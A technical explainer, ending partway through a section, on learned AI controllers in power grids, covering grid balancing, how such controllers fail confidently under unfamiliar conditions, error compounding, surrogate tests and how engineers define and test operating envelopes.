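# AI controllers in power grids and other critical infrastructure: detecting and handling unfamiliar conditions

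## What AI controllers do in a power grid, and what counts as unfamiliar

A power grid is the network of power plants, lines, transformers and switches that supplies electricity to its users. Computers have helped to run grids for decades, mostly using rules and equations that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller instead acquires its mapping from measurements to actions by training on past or simulated data. It tends to do well in situations that resemble those data. In other situations it still issues commands, and they may give no sign that anything is wrong. The harm from a wrong command depends on how much authority the controller has and how the grid reacts.

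### Keeping a grid in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Frequency is the gauge. Alternating current runs at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of the spinning mass of turbines and generators, which slow down and take the frequency with them. A short formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

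df/dt = −f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

Here f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, S is the combined rating of the spinning machines, and H is their inertia constant, which is the number of seconds their stored rotational energy could supply power at that rating. If a 1-gigawatt plant drops out of a 50-hertz grid with 25 gigawatts of spinning machines and an H of 5 seconds, the frequency starts to fall by 0.2 hertz per second.

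Swissgrid's *Balancing roadmap* explains that electricity generation and consumption never match exactly, because forecasts are imperfect and plants fail without notice. Swissgrid, Switzerland's transmission system operator, runs the country's high-voltage network. Like its counterparts elsewhere, it buys reserves, which are power plants, storage systems or consumers that change their output or demand on instruction.

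A power grid responds to disturbances in stages. Inertia resists a fall in frequency from the first milliseconds, and protective relays disconnect a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second. Over the next seconds, containment reserves stop the frequency from falling further. Restoration reserves then bring it back up. *Forecasting Intra-Hour Imbalances* (2019) gives them a maximum response time of 2 minutes if they are automatic (aFRR) and 15 minutes if an operator orders them (mFRR). If all of this falls short, *Nordic balancing philosophy* lists the automatic disconnection of customers as a last resort. Slower decisions, such as setting tomorrow's generation schedule or choosing which line to take out for maintenance, are made on timescales longer than 15 minutes.

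Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies by location, so operators have to keep it within a set range at every substation. Each line can also carry only a limited current, because current heats the line, which makes it sag and can damage it. If an overload lasts, protection equipment switches the line off. Its power then moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes this chain from a local overload to a cascading failure as a large part of the risk in modern grid operation.

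Operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, whether a line, a transformer or a power plant. For example, two identical parallel lines may each carry only half their limit, because either must be able to take over the other's load. The rule also helps determine the size of reserves. Swissgrid (2025) plans its purchases so that it can cope alone with the sudden outage of the country's largest power plant. According to the software vendor N-SIDE, operators in continental Europe compare the N-1 figure with a statistical estimate of forecast errors and buy whichever is larger.

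### The control loop and its learned parts

Running a grid means measuring, deciding and acting in a continuous loop. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. Some readings are missing or wrong, so a program called a state estimator looks for the set of voltages and flows that best fits all the readings together. People and optimisation software then choose what to do, and the control centre sends generators new output levels, opens or closes a switch, or calls on reserves. Each action changes the next measurements, so a wrong action can move a controller further and further from the conditions in which it works well.

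Learned components enter this loop at several points, most commonly in forecasting. Elia's *Documentation of the methodology used for the system imbalance forecasts* (2022) describes a typical case. The Belgian operator trains machine-learning models on historical data. Every minute, the models predict the average imbalance for the current quarter-hour and the next, and the probability that it will fall in each of several ranges. These forecasts don't control equipment directly, but people and programs use them to estimate how much reserve they need, so forecast errors affect the grid through those estimates.

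AI can also approximate the solution to an optimisation problem called *optimal power flow*, which finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand while keeping every line and voltage within its limits. The security-constrained version also requires the N-1 rule to hold. Solving the problem is slow on a large grid. A neural network trained on many grid states paired with the solver's answers can return an approximate answer almost at once, but that answer is not guaranteed to respect the limits.

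In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions in a simulator rather than from ready-made answers. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The result is a *policy*, a function (often a neural network) that turns an observation into an action.

Dogoulis and Cordy describe such a policy in Grid2Op, a widely used grid simulator. Its observation contains the line loadings, voltages, switch positions and waiting times. Most of its actions change the grid's *topology* by reconnecting equipment inside a substation or switching a line in or out, so that power takes another path. The policy takes no action until the most heavily loaded line reaches a threshold. It then ranks the permitted actions by the overload that a second network predicts for each, and picks from a shortlist.

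The main appeal of AI controllers is that they choose actions quickly. On a test grid with 36 substations and 66,978 possible actions, simulating the candidates one by one took about 184 milliseconds per step, while the learned method took under 1 millisecond and collected 94.6% of the reward. The same experiments also show that poor control can make a grid fail quickly. On a grid of only 14 substations, a policy that chose actions at random lasted 1.6 steps on average, while a competent one lasted 2,017.

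The newest component is the language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which reads procedures, alarms and maintenance requests and answers an operator's questions. In the projects below, it is not connected directly to the equipment and can affect it only through the person who reads the answers.

### What acts, what advises and what remains research

At least one national operator, Swissgrid, lets a system that it calls AI act on the grid without waiting for a person. Its Optimizer Autopilot determines which balancing energy Switzerland needs and activates it, according to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. The system began as a decision aid that control-room staff distrusted and hardly used, and at one stage the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. The team turned it into an autopilot between January and May 2025. Operators still watch the grid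 and regularly check the results. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the tool uses the slower manual reserve first and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations.

Judging by the functions the company lists, the tool probably combines a learned forecast with a cost-minimising selection step, rather than using a policy trained by trial and error. That would make it easier to check. Steiner, a communication manager at Swissgrid, gives no error rates and doesn't describe how the tool behaves on days unlike those in its data.

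The Nordic countries have automated the same task on a larger scale. Statnett's *Confirmation of mFRR EAM go live March 4th 2025* announced that their four operators planned to switch on that date from manual balancing in 60-minute periods to automated balancing in 15-minute periods. Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024) describes the process, which repeats every 15 minutes. Each operator forecasts the imbalance in each of its zones and turns the forecast into a request. A common algorithm then selects the cheapest bids, which are activated.

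In the trial before the launch, the share of time with no manual reserve active fell from 13% to 0.1%, because the algorithm acted on every forecast imbalance, however small, while a human operator would often have waited. The system uses ordinary optimisation for the selection, and the four operators don't describe their forecasts as machine-learned. It is still relevant here because it adjusts generators based on a forecast, with little chance for anyone to object.

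Most operators do much less than that. The Texas operator ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast the charge level of the state's batteries and the demand from its large flexible loads, up to a week ahead. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes these forecasts as tools for analysing issues in the market. It lists a faster security-constrained optimal power flow under "potential uses" and calls its assessments preliminary. The Norwegian operator Statnett put machine-learning load forecasts online years earlier, as described in its *Developing and deploying machine learning models for online load forecasts* (2018).

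The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT has a topology tool called GridOptions in its control room. *GridOptions tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions* says it recommends ways to manage the next day's congestion, and *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* counts it among the first AI-based decision aids in any transmission control room. Information passes only from the tool to the human operator, who decides. A review by NESO, the British system operator, found that topology optimisers were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that a handful of grid operators were in the early stages of adding machine learning.

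Language-model assistants have a similarly indirect role in controlling the grid. In 2025, California's grid operator set up a pilot in which an assistant looks for anomalies in maintenance requests and suggests next steps. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that human operators keep the final decision. In July 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still testing such tools in its replica of a control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

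Reinforcement learning for transmission grids is still at the research stage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports limited real-world deployment despite strong results in simulated competitions. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a German project that tests its agents on models of real grids. The project aims to eventually build a tool that recommends actions to control-room operators rather than controlling the grid itself.

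None of these operators describes a learned controller in the full sense, meaning a policy that acts on a transmission grid without being asked. They do describe steadily giving more authority to forecasts and the algorithms behind them. Swissgrid's tool went from giving advice that was ignored to acting automatically in about five months. In the United States, Wilden (2026) found in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities hold back from wider use partly because of inconsistent outputs and outputs that no one can audit afterwards.

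Elsewhere, reinforcement learning has been tested on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) follows a policy from simulation to an industrial plant that produces heat and power. Over 90 simulated days, the policy beat the rule-based controller on cost (7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour) and on deviation in heat supply (0.9 against 1.1 kelvin). Over three days on the real plant, it cost slightly more than the rule-based controller (8.6 against 8.3 cents), and its deviation in heat supply rose to 3.5 kelvin while the rule-based controller's stayed at 1.1.

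The trial lasted only three days, so the weather or the plant's workload could account for some of the difference. But the engineers had calibrated their simulator, and the study reports no storm or breakdown. The policy was controlling an ordinary plant that didn't respond quite as the simulated one had.

### Four ways to leave the training distribution

The *training distribution* is the range of situations in the data engineers used to fit a controller, together with how often each occurs. A situation is *out-of-distribution* if the training distribution leaves it out or makes it very improbable. Let s be the true state of the grid, o the instrument readings, a the controller's action and s′ the state that follows. Conditions can differ from the training data in the states s that occur, the grid's response (the probability of s′ given s and a), the network layout, or the relation between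 o and s.

**Unusual inputs** occur when, for example, a heatwave pushes air-conditioning load above anything in the record. The meters are accurate and the grid obeys the same physics, but the controller has no examples near this load and has to extrapolate. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes the general risk that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data represent poorly. Researchers can create a mild version of this problem on purpose. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests a frozen policy under stronger load uncertainty than it met in training.

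Inputs can also be unusual without being extreme. During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, weekday peak load fell by 10.4% on average in the territory of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) uses the episode to explain why models decay. Loads that low were already common at weekends, but no model had been trained on them for ordinary working days. A check that compares each measurement with its historical minimum and maximum would have passed every reading.

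**Changed dynamics.** Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters that do not by themselves add inertia as a heavy spinning turbine does. In the earlier example, the loss of a 1-gigawatt plant made the grid's frequency fall by 0.2 hertz per second. If inverters replace half of the spinning machines, the same loss makes it fall by 0.4 hertz per second, so it drops a full hertz in 2.5 seconds instead of 5 if nothing else intervenes. Before the loss, the frequency, load and flows may look exactly as they did in training, so no single snapshot of them reveals that the grid will respond differently.

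The change is already large enough that the Nordic operators created a new product for it, called fast frequency reserve. *Nordic balancing philosophy* defines this as a faster service than the ordinary containment reserve, for times of low inertia. Other controllers can also alter the dynamics. In thousands of simulations by RAND researchers, overall grid performance began to decline as more operators gained AI capabilities. Operators without AI struggled to respond to moves they did not expect.

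A grid's structure changes when a line goes out of service. The power that the line carried takes other paths, and an action that used to relieve a bottleneck may now make one worse. Training can include each single outage but not every combination of outages. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single outages, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Real storms can cause more than three outages at once. Walter and colleagues explain that PJM's tools and procedures suit the typical problem of one contingency and one overloaded element, but a windstorm in 2022 left the operator with 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several constraints at the same time. PJM had to order customers disconnected in advance to keep the failure from spreading. Those tools were conventional, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to machine learning, but a learned policy adds to it. *Hierarchical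 Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* notes that policies trained on one grid frequently fail on another. A grid that has lost 16 lines differs in some respects from the one the policy was trained on, so the policy could fail there too.

**Faulty sensing.** Suppose a meter sticks at 60% loading while the actual load on the line rises past its limit. The grid may be in a state familiar to the controller, and the reading is ordinary, but the reading no longer matches the state. A state estimator can often catch the fault by comparing the stuck meter's reading with those of nearby meters, if there are enough of them.

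Grid operators routinely encounter bad data. ERCOT traced most of its market price anomalies to wrong inputs in the program that dispatches its generators, and some of these problems could stay hidden for more than six months. On 9 March 2025, days after the Nordic automated market launched, incorrect capacity figures led it to report a price of −10,000 euros per megawatt-hour in three zones. The correct price was −500, according to Montel, an energy news and data firm. Neither case involved a learned controller or a stuck meter, but both show that bad inputs can pass through an automated system and distort its results before anyone notices.

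The four kinds of unfamiliar conditions need different remedies, and they often occur together. A severe storm can cause unusual loads, cut power lines and stop instruments from reporting within the same hour.

### Rare events and uncovered ones

An event that is rare in operation can still be familiar to the controller if its training data covers it. The sudden loss of a country's largest power plant may happen only once in several years, but engineers can simulate it ten thousand times, at every hour of the day and every level of wind, and train the controller on the results. A quiet afternoon can also fall outside the training data, as happened on those pandemic weekdays.

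How familiar a situation is therefore depends on how many similar cases the training data contain, where similar means alike in the conditions that matter for the decision. A thousand simulated outages on mild spring days don't cover an outage in a heatwave. Simulated events are also of little use if the simulator gets the response wrong, as the heat-and-power plant suggests. A situation with only a handful of real examples may fall within the range of the data but still be too rare for the model to fit it well. To allow for this, ERCOT runs an additional forecast from a different type of model alongside its usual ones for some extreme weather.

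The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is therefore a matter of degree, and it shifts over time. Turbines retire and data centres connect, so a controller that covered its grid well when it was trained does so a little less well each year. Walter and colleagues, who work at an operator with long experience of such models, acknowledge that the hard part is deciding when a slow decline in performance justifies switching to the backup system or retraining the model.

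## Why a learned controller acts confidently on conditions it never saw

A policy is a mathematical function, so a computer can evaluate it for any set of readings, including readings unlike any in the training data. The calculation doesn't check whether the readings are familiar. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) states that controllers trained by reinforcement learning "fail silently" in situations far from their training. It also notes that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to a harmful decision. Whether it does depends on how the controller extends what it has learned and on how the grid reacts.

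### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A plot of the output against one input is a straight line with a single kink. Joining many units gives a function made of straight segments that meet at kinks.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, set out what follows from this. The possible inputs divide into a finite number of regions, and inside region r the network computes

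f(x) = V_r · x + a_r

where x is the list of readings, and the matrix V_r and the vector a_r stay constant throughout the region. Because the number of regions is finite, some of them must extend to infinity. Anyone who starts at zero and moves in a fixed direction eventually enters such a region and stays in it. From there on, each output of the network follows one straight line.

Within the range of the data, the network can follow a curve with many short straight pieces because training corrects any piece that strays, but nothing corrects the slope past the last data point. For example, the heat that a current produces in a line grows with the square of the current. Suppose a network learns this from lines loaded up to 100% of their limit, and its last straight piece passes through the correct values at 80% and 100%. If the heat at 100% counts as 1, that piece has a slope of 1.8. The network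 then returns 1.9 at 150% loading, where the true value is 2.25, and 2.8 at 200%, where the true value is 4. These estimates are 16% and 30% too low, and underestimates do the most harm during such overloads.

Networks with other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. The output of a tanh unit levels off at both ends, so a network of them also levels off far from the data, but training doesn't test whether its output there is correct either.

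### Confidence that grows with distance

A policy that switches lines has to pick from a list of separate actions. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

The probability of each action depends only on the differences between scores. If two actions score 2a and a, the first gets a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), which is 0.73 at a = 1 and 0.993 at a = 5. As an input moves further out along a straight line, the scores grow, and so does the gap between them. The first action's probability therefore rises, even though there is no more evidence for it.

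Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with a softmax output, provided that V_r has no two identical rows in any region. (Identical rows would mean two options whose scores rise and fall by exactly the same amount.) For almost every input x, the probability of one option at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows. This happens because, for large enough α, the scores are α · V_r · x + a_r, so unless the two largest slopes are equal, one score exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α.

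The theorem is about classifiers, such as programs that sort images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) writes a policy that chooses from a list of actions in the same form as a classifier, so the theorem also applies to a ReLU policy that picks switching actions. But the softmax probability means something different in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It is how often the policy would pick an action, and nothing in training ties it to the chance that the action is right.

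The condition on the rows is weak, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it. The more important limit is that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, which voltages and line loadings can't. The theorem also gives no figure for how far an input must move before the network becomes highly confident. Still, a modest physical change can be a large change in the network's input, because engineers usually rescale each reading by its standard deviation in the training data. If frequency varied with a standard deviation of 0.02 hertz in training, a fall from 50 to 49 hertz moves that input by 50 standard deviations. Hein and colleagues also produced high-confidence errors on images, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply there because pixel values have fixed limits.

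Some obvious repairs fail. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to tone down an overconfident classifier, only delays the effect, since the gap between scores still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence outputs can't help when the wrong outputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues prove, however, that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, spread their probability almost evenly over all options once the input is far from every example. They also lowered ordinary networks' confidence on noise and unrelated pictures by training them to give even probabilities on noise images.

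Later work on controllers has mostly looked for the warning outside the softmax output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues measure distances in an inner layer of the policy network. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, compares the predictions of several networks. He warns that after storm damage, an inverter fault or an unusual surge in demand, a policy controlling a local grid may confidently set voltages badly or overload a branch.

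### Shortcuts in the training data

Training rewards whatever predicts the right answer in the data, including things that merely accompany it. Load follows the clock closely, so the hour of day can stand in for load. Let L be the measured load and g(h) the usual load at hour h. If L and g(h) are nearly equal throughout the training data, then a controller that relies on the mixture

w · L + (1 − w) · g(h)

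does equally well for every value of w. The data can't settle which one the network ends up with. Meters are noisy and clocks aren't, so relying on the clock can even reduce the training error.

Controllers with different values of w would score the same in a test on ordinary days, but they respond differently when load differs from its usual level for the hour. If load is 10% below that level, a controller with w = 1 takes the whole drop into account, one with w = 0.5 takes in half of it, and one with w = 0 none of it. Peak load fell by about that much on pandemic weekdays in PJM's territory.

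Anything that stays constant in the training data can cause the same trouble. Two identical parallel lines that bring 100 megawatts into a town carry 50 each. A network that learns "each line carries half the import" makes no error until one line goes out of service, and then it underestimates the flow on the other by half. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) covers the general case for power flow surrogates, which are networks that replace the slow physical calculation of voltages and flows from given loads and generation. A surrogate fitted to one grid layout is systematically wrong after an outage, even if the distribution of loads is unchanged, because the outage changes the equations that link loads to voltages and the surrogate's weights encode the old ones. Some designs avoid this by taking the current layout as an input.

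### How errors build up

The clearest mathematics for how a controller's mistakes lead to further mistakes comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert. In a grid, the expert could be an experienced operator or a slow optimiser. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives bounds for two ways of training.

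Suppose the controller makes T decisions, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the controller departs from the expert's choice with an average probability ε in the states the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the controller is in such states, so the chance that it makes a mistake at some point is at most T · ε. After that it may be in states that the data leave out, where nothing limits its error rate. At worst it pays the maximum cost for all remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives

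extra cost ≤ T² · ε

The remedy is to collect data where the controller actually goes. In the method DAgger (dataset aggregation), engineers run the controller, ask the expert what it would have done in every state the controller reached, add those answers to the data, retrain and repeat. Now ε is the error rate in the controller's own states. To bound the cost, compare a day in which the controller makes the first t decisions and the expert the rest with a day in which the controller makes one decision more. The two days differ by a single decision, after which the expert is in charge. Call the largest possible cost of one such wrong decision u. Adding up T of these differences gives

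extra cost ≤ u · T · ε

and DAgger adds a constant that does not grow with T.

A day has 288 five-minute steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound without corrective data is 288² × 0.001, or about 83, in units of the largest cost per step. That is more than a quarter of the highest possible cost for a day. With corrective data and u = 1, the bound is 288 × 0.001, or about 0.29, plus the constant.

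Both are worst-case bounds, and a real controller may do far better, but errors can compound even in simple problems. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. With the same numbers, his formula gives about 35 expected mistakes in a day, whereas the training error rate alone would give fewer than one.

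The value of u matters as much as the method. Setting it to 1 assumes that the expert could repair any mistake with no more total harm than one bad step causes. That is true of a poor battery setting that the next command corrects, but not of a switching action that trips a second line and starts a cascade. If no later action can undo the damage, u approaches 288 and the bound returns to 83.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the states the policy itself reaches, which avoids the worst of this problem as long as the simulator is accurate. When the real equipment responds differently from the simulator, as in the heat-and-power plant, the policy can again drift into states its training never covered.

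### What an average leaves out

Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average total reward over training. Rare situations contribute little to that average. Suppose one training day in a thousand brings a severe storm. Policy A earns 100.5 points on an ordinary day and nothing in a storm, because it blacks out the grid. Policy B earns 100 points every day. The averages are about 100.4 and 100, so training selects A. It would select B only if the blackout carried a penalty of more than about 400 points on top of the lost reward.

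Ten thousand simulated days would also contain only about ten of these storms, too few to cover every combination of load, wind and outages that a storm can bring. Yet decisions matter most in stressed conditions. Dogoulis and Cordy note that doing nothing is often the best choice when a grid is far from its limits, but that good decisions become crucial near an overload.

Designers can make dangerous situations count for more in training. Dogoulis and Cordy train their policy only on decisions in hazardous states, so calm hours don't dominate its learning. Zhang applies a penalty of 1,000,000 to any action that leaves the simulator unable to find a valid state of the grid, and a weight of 1,000 to ordinary violations of voltage and loading limits. He also has the network estimate the whole range of possible returns, because an action with a good average return can have a terrible worst case.

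Adding safety limits to the training goal does not reliably make a controller safer in unfamiliar conditions. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulation benchmark for reinforcement learning in power systems, includes policies that control voltage in a local grid. When the test used tighter voltage limits, a policy trained with an explicit constraint broke them in 7.94 of 48 steps on average, compared with 4.91 for a policy trained without it. Neither policy had notably broken the limits under the original conditions, so a test there would not have revealed the difference.

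### Why the chosen action can flip

A learned controller that chooses switching actions may seem erratic to operators even when its inputs have barely changed, because it takes whichever action scores highest, however small the margin. If reconnecting substation 4 scores 3.02 and reconnecting substation 9 scores 3.01, a small metering error can reverse the order, and the controller reconfigures a different part of the grid. Near-ties like this are common when there are thousands of possible actions. Equipment also has a waiting time between operations, so the controller may be unable to reverse the choice at the next step. By contrast, a controller that sets a generator's output usually responds to a slightly different reading with a slightly different setting.

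Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured how often this happens. They took a published switching agent for a simulated grid of 14 nodes and corrupted its readings but not the grid itself. Each fault set one reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, and lasted 30 minutes on average. The faults changed 6 of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps when each five-minute step had a 20% chance of a new fault, or about one bad reading at any time. They changed 34 per 1,000 when every step had a new fault.

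The replacement actions had almost nothing in common with the originals, averaging 0.004 to 0.005 on a scale where identical actions score 1 and unrelated ones 0. Some were probably extra actions at moments when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, since the agent earned clearly less reward per action than before.

Total reward and survival time stayed above 90% of their normal values, except when a new fault arrived at every step. An agent can therefore pass a test of its overall results and still give advice that would baffle an operator. A program that had learned when and how to falsify readings did much more damage, cutting total reward, survival time and reward per action to below 30% of normal.

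### Tests outside the training range

A controller may rank its actions with a surrogate, as Dogoulis and Cordy's does, so the surrogate's errors on conditions left out of training matter for control. Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates on such conditions in *Beyond Accuracy*. They trained eight power flow networks on a 14-node grid, then tested the networks on 50 layouts of the grid's lines and with loads that were higher, lower, more variable or more uneven than in training.

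Liu and colleagues checked whether the estimated voltages implied a physically possible state. The "practical" version of their check is lenient, accepting a power mismatch of up to twice the size of the loads and line-flow errors about as large as the flows or loads themselves. When the layouts were altered but the loads were familiar, between 9.6% and 21.8% of the outputs passed, depending on the network. When the loads were shifted too, at most 5.9% passed. On the 20 most heavily altered layouts with shifted loads, no output from any of the eight networks passed.

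The shift doesn't fully explain the failures. When Liu and colleagues put all 50 layouts into the training data, only 5.7% to 19.3% of the outputs passed, so these networks modeled the physics poorly even without the shift. The extra data helped only the two networks that take in the layout and combine information across it. The other six did worse, perhaps because they had to give one answer for 50 different sets of equations.

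Many of the failing outputs had small voltage errors. An output can fail despite a small voltage error because the power on a line depends on the small difference between the voltages at its two ends. If these are 1.00 and 0.99 of the nominal value, and the network estimates the second as 0.995, that voltage is off by only half a percent. But the estimated difference is half the true one, and the estimated flow shrinks with it. An engineer who looked only at voltage error would judge the network to be very accurate.

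Moving to a larger grid is harder still. Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, trained three designs on grids of 30, 57 and 118 nodes and tested them on one with 500. Training on all three small grids together was about as good as training on the best one alone, and both were much worse than training on the large grid itself. Penalising violations of power balance instead of differences from a solver's answers improved the two designs whose training had no physical term. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training improved one design's results on the large grid by up to 54.6%. Randomly removing additional lines and generators had mixed effects, perhaps because some of the resulting grids could not exist.

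### Language-model assistants

Engineers who train a grid policy in a simulator can list the load profiles, outages and years of weather they used, and check, at least roughly, whether today's conditions are among them. Control room staff can't do this for a language model. The training text is enormous, developers seldom publish it in full, and a utility can't find out whether it covers the restoration procedure for one of its own substations. The model's inputs have no normal range either, because the same alarm can be worded in countless ways.

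A language model also ends in a softmax, which picks the next fragment of text from a fixed vocabulary. Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly, because text can't be multiplied by α. But a high probability only marks a fragment as a likely continuation of the text, and is no more closely linked to safety than it is in a switching policy. Suppose a utility's rule for earthing a line differs from common practice and appears nowhere in the training text or the prompt. The model will then probably give the common practice, as fluently as it would give a correct answer.

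Errors can build up here too, because each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. If an answer starts from a mistaken assumption about which breaker is open, the later steps may be consistent with each other and still be wrong for the grid. Ross and colleagues' analysis covers this kind of sequence prediction, but their bounds depend on an error rate, and nobody can state one that holds for every open-ended question an assistant might answer. A person reading the answer can stop the errors from building up if they spot the false assumption. Spotting it is harder than checking a switching policy's proposal, which an operator can run through a power flow simulation before acting on it.

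### When unfamiliar conditions do little harm

A neural network does not always fail outside its training data. Sanghi and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which training on single outages improved results on double outages of the same grid. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports "only modest performance degradation" when battery-scheduling policies were applied to rearranged versions of their power networks. Average accuracy stayed near its original level in most cases, at about 75% on a 34-node network and 55% on a 69-node network. However, the rearrangements were moderate, and an accuracy of 55% has less room to fall.

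A learned controller that tolerates some unfamiliar conditions can fail sharply on others. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), a policy decides how many copies of a computing service to run as demand changes. The policy was trained on one randomly varying pattern of demand. It never violated its service targets when demand was steady, periodic or steadily rising, but it had 13.7 violations under bursts and 19.1 under sudden spikes. A second learning method had 8.1 violations under bursts while running more copies throughout. A well-tuned rule based on current processor use beat many of the learned policies under such shifts.

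In voltage control, by contrast, learned policies can do better than the conventional rule outside their training conditions. That rule, called droop, adjusts a device's output in proportion to the voltage deviation. In the *PowerZooJax* test with tighter limits, voltage went outside the limits in 5.97 of 48 steps under droop, 4.91 under the best learned policies and 8.73 with no control. Under heavier load, the figures were 0.33 for droop, 0.23 for the learned policies and 0.93 for no control. The learned policies kept their advantage in both tests, though the margins are small and come from a simulator.

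Conventional controllers rest on assumptions of their own, and PJM's planning tools had trouble with a windstorm that broke theirs. The loss of inertia gives a case that can be worked out exactly. Suppose a controller orders extra power in proportion to the frequency deviation x, and the power arrives after a delay τ. Ignoring other damping, the deviation follows

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

where k is inversely proportional to the inertia of the grid. The frequency settles if k · τ is below π/2, or about 1.57, and above that it swings more and more widely. A controller tuned to k · τ = 1 is stable. If inverters replace half of the spinning machines, k doubles, k · τ becomes 2, and the same controller makes the grid unstable. The formula gives no warning during operation either, but an engineer can use it to calculate, before the controller ever runs, how much inertia the grid can afford to lose.

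## Setting the permitted operating conditions and testing beyond them

For a conventional controller, engineers can calculate the minimum inertia the grid must have for the controller to act. They have no such formula for a neural network, so they have to choose its limits from the training data and from tests. The written limits define the *operating envelope*, the set of conditions in which the controller may act.

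### Writing the envelope

Defining the permitted operating conditions starts with listing every variable that could change which action is right or what effect it has. The obvious ones are load, wind and solar output, line loadings and voltages. Inertia belongs on the list even if the controller gets no reading of it, because the same command has a different effect when inertia is low.

The state of the instruments and the control-room software matters too. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) list 14 kinds of critical systems and tools, from remote metering and the state estimator to phone lines and outage schedules, and consider how losing each one would affect a human operator. An engineer can go through the same list for a controller and write down which tools it may work without and how old each tool's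 data may be.

Here is part of a possible envelope for a controller that switches lines in a 50-line region. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Permitted | Covered by the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 400 to 1,000 MW | 350 to 1,050 MW |
| Air temperature | −5 to 35 °C | −8 to 36 °C |
| Load when above 30 °C | At most 900 MW | No hours above 900 MW |
| Inertia constant | At least 3 seconds | 3 to 6 seconds, all simulated |
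| Lines out of service | At most one | All 50 single outages, 40 of 1,225 pairs |
| Meter readings | At most 10 seconds old | Delays up to 20 seconds, no stuck meters |

The row on hot weather shows why separate ranges aren't enough. The data include a load of 950 megawatts and a temperature of 34 degrees, but never both at once. The last row shows that a stuck meter can pass the limit on age, because it can still send a fresh reading every second. The envelope needs a further check to catch it.

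Checking how well the data cover combinations of variables quickly gets harder as variables are added. One method is to split each variable into bands, forming a grid of cells, and count the data points in each cell. Eight variables with five bands each give 390,625 cells. A year of five-minute readings has only 105,120 points, so at least 73% of the cells are empty. Some of those are physically impossible, such as full solar output at midnight. For the rest, engineers have to simulate the missing cases or exclude them from the envelope. Even a cell with many readings may be poorly covered, because 50 readings from one afternoon are nearly the same example.

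### How aviation turns the idea into requirements

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggests the cell-counting method, among others, in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). EASA distinguishes the *operational domain*, which covers all the conditions in which the whole system has to work, from the *operational design domain* (ODD), which covers those the learned component is designed for. The ODD can be narrower. For example, a grid's control system has to work through every storm, but its learned part may be confined to calmer days.

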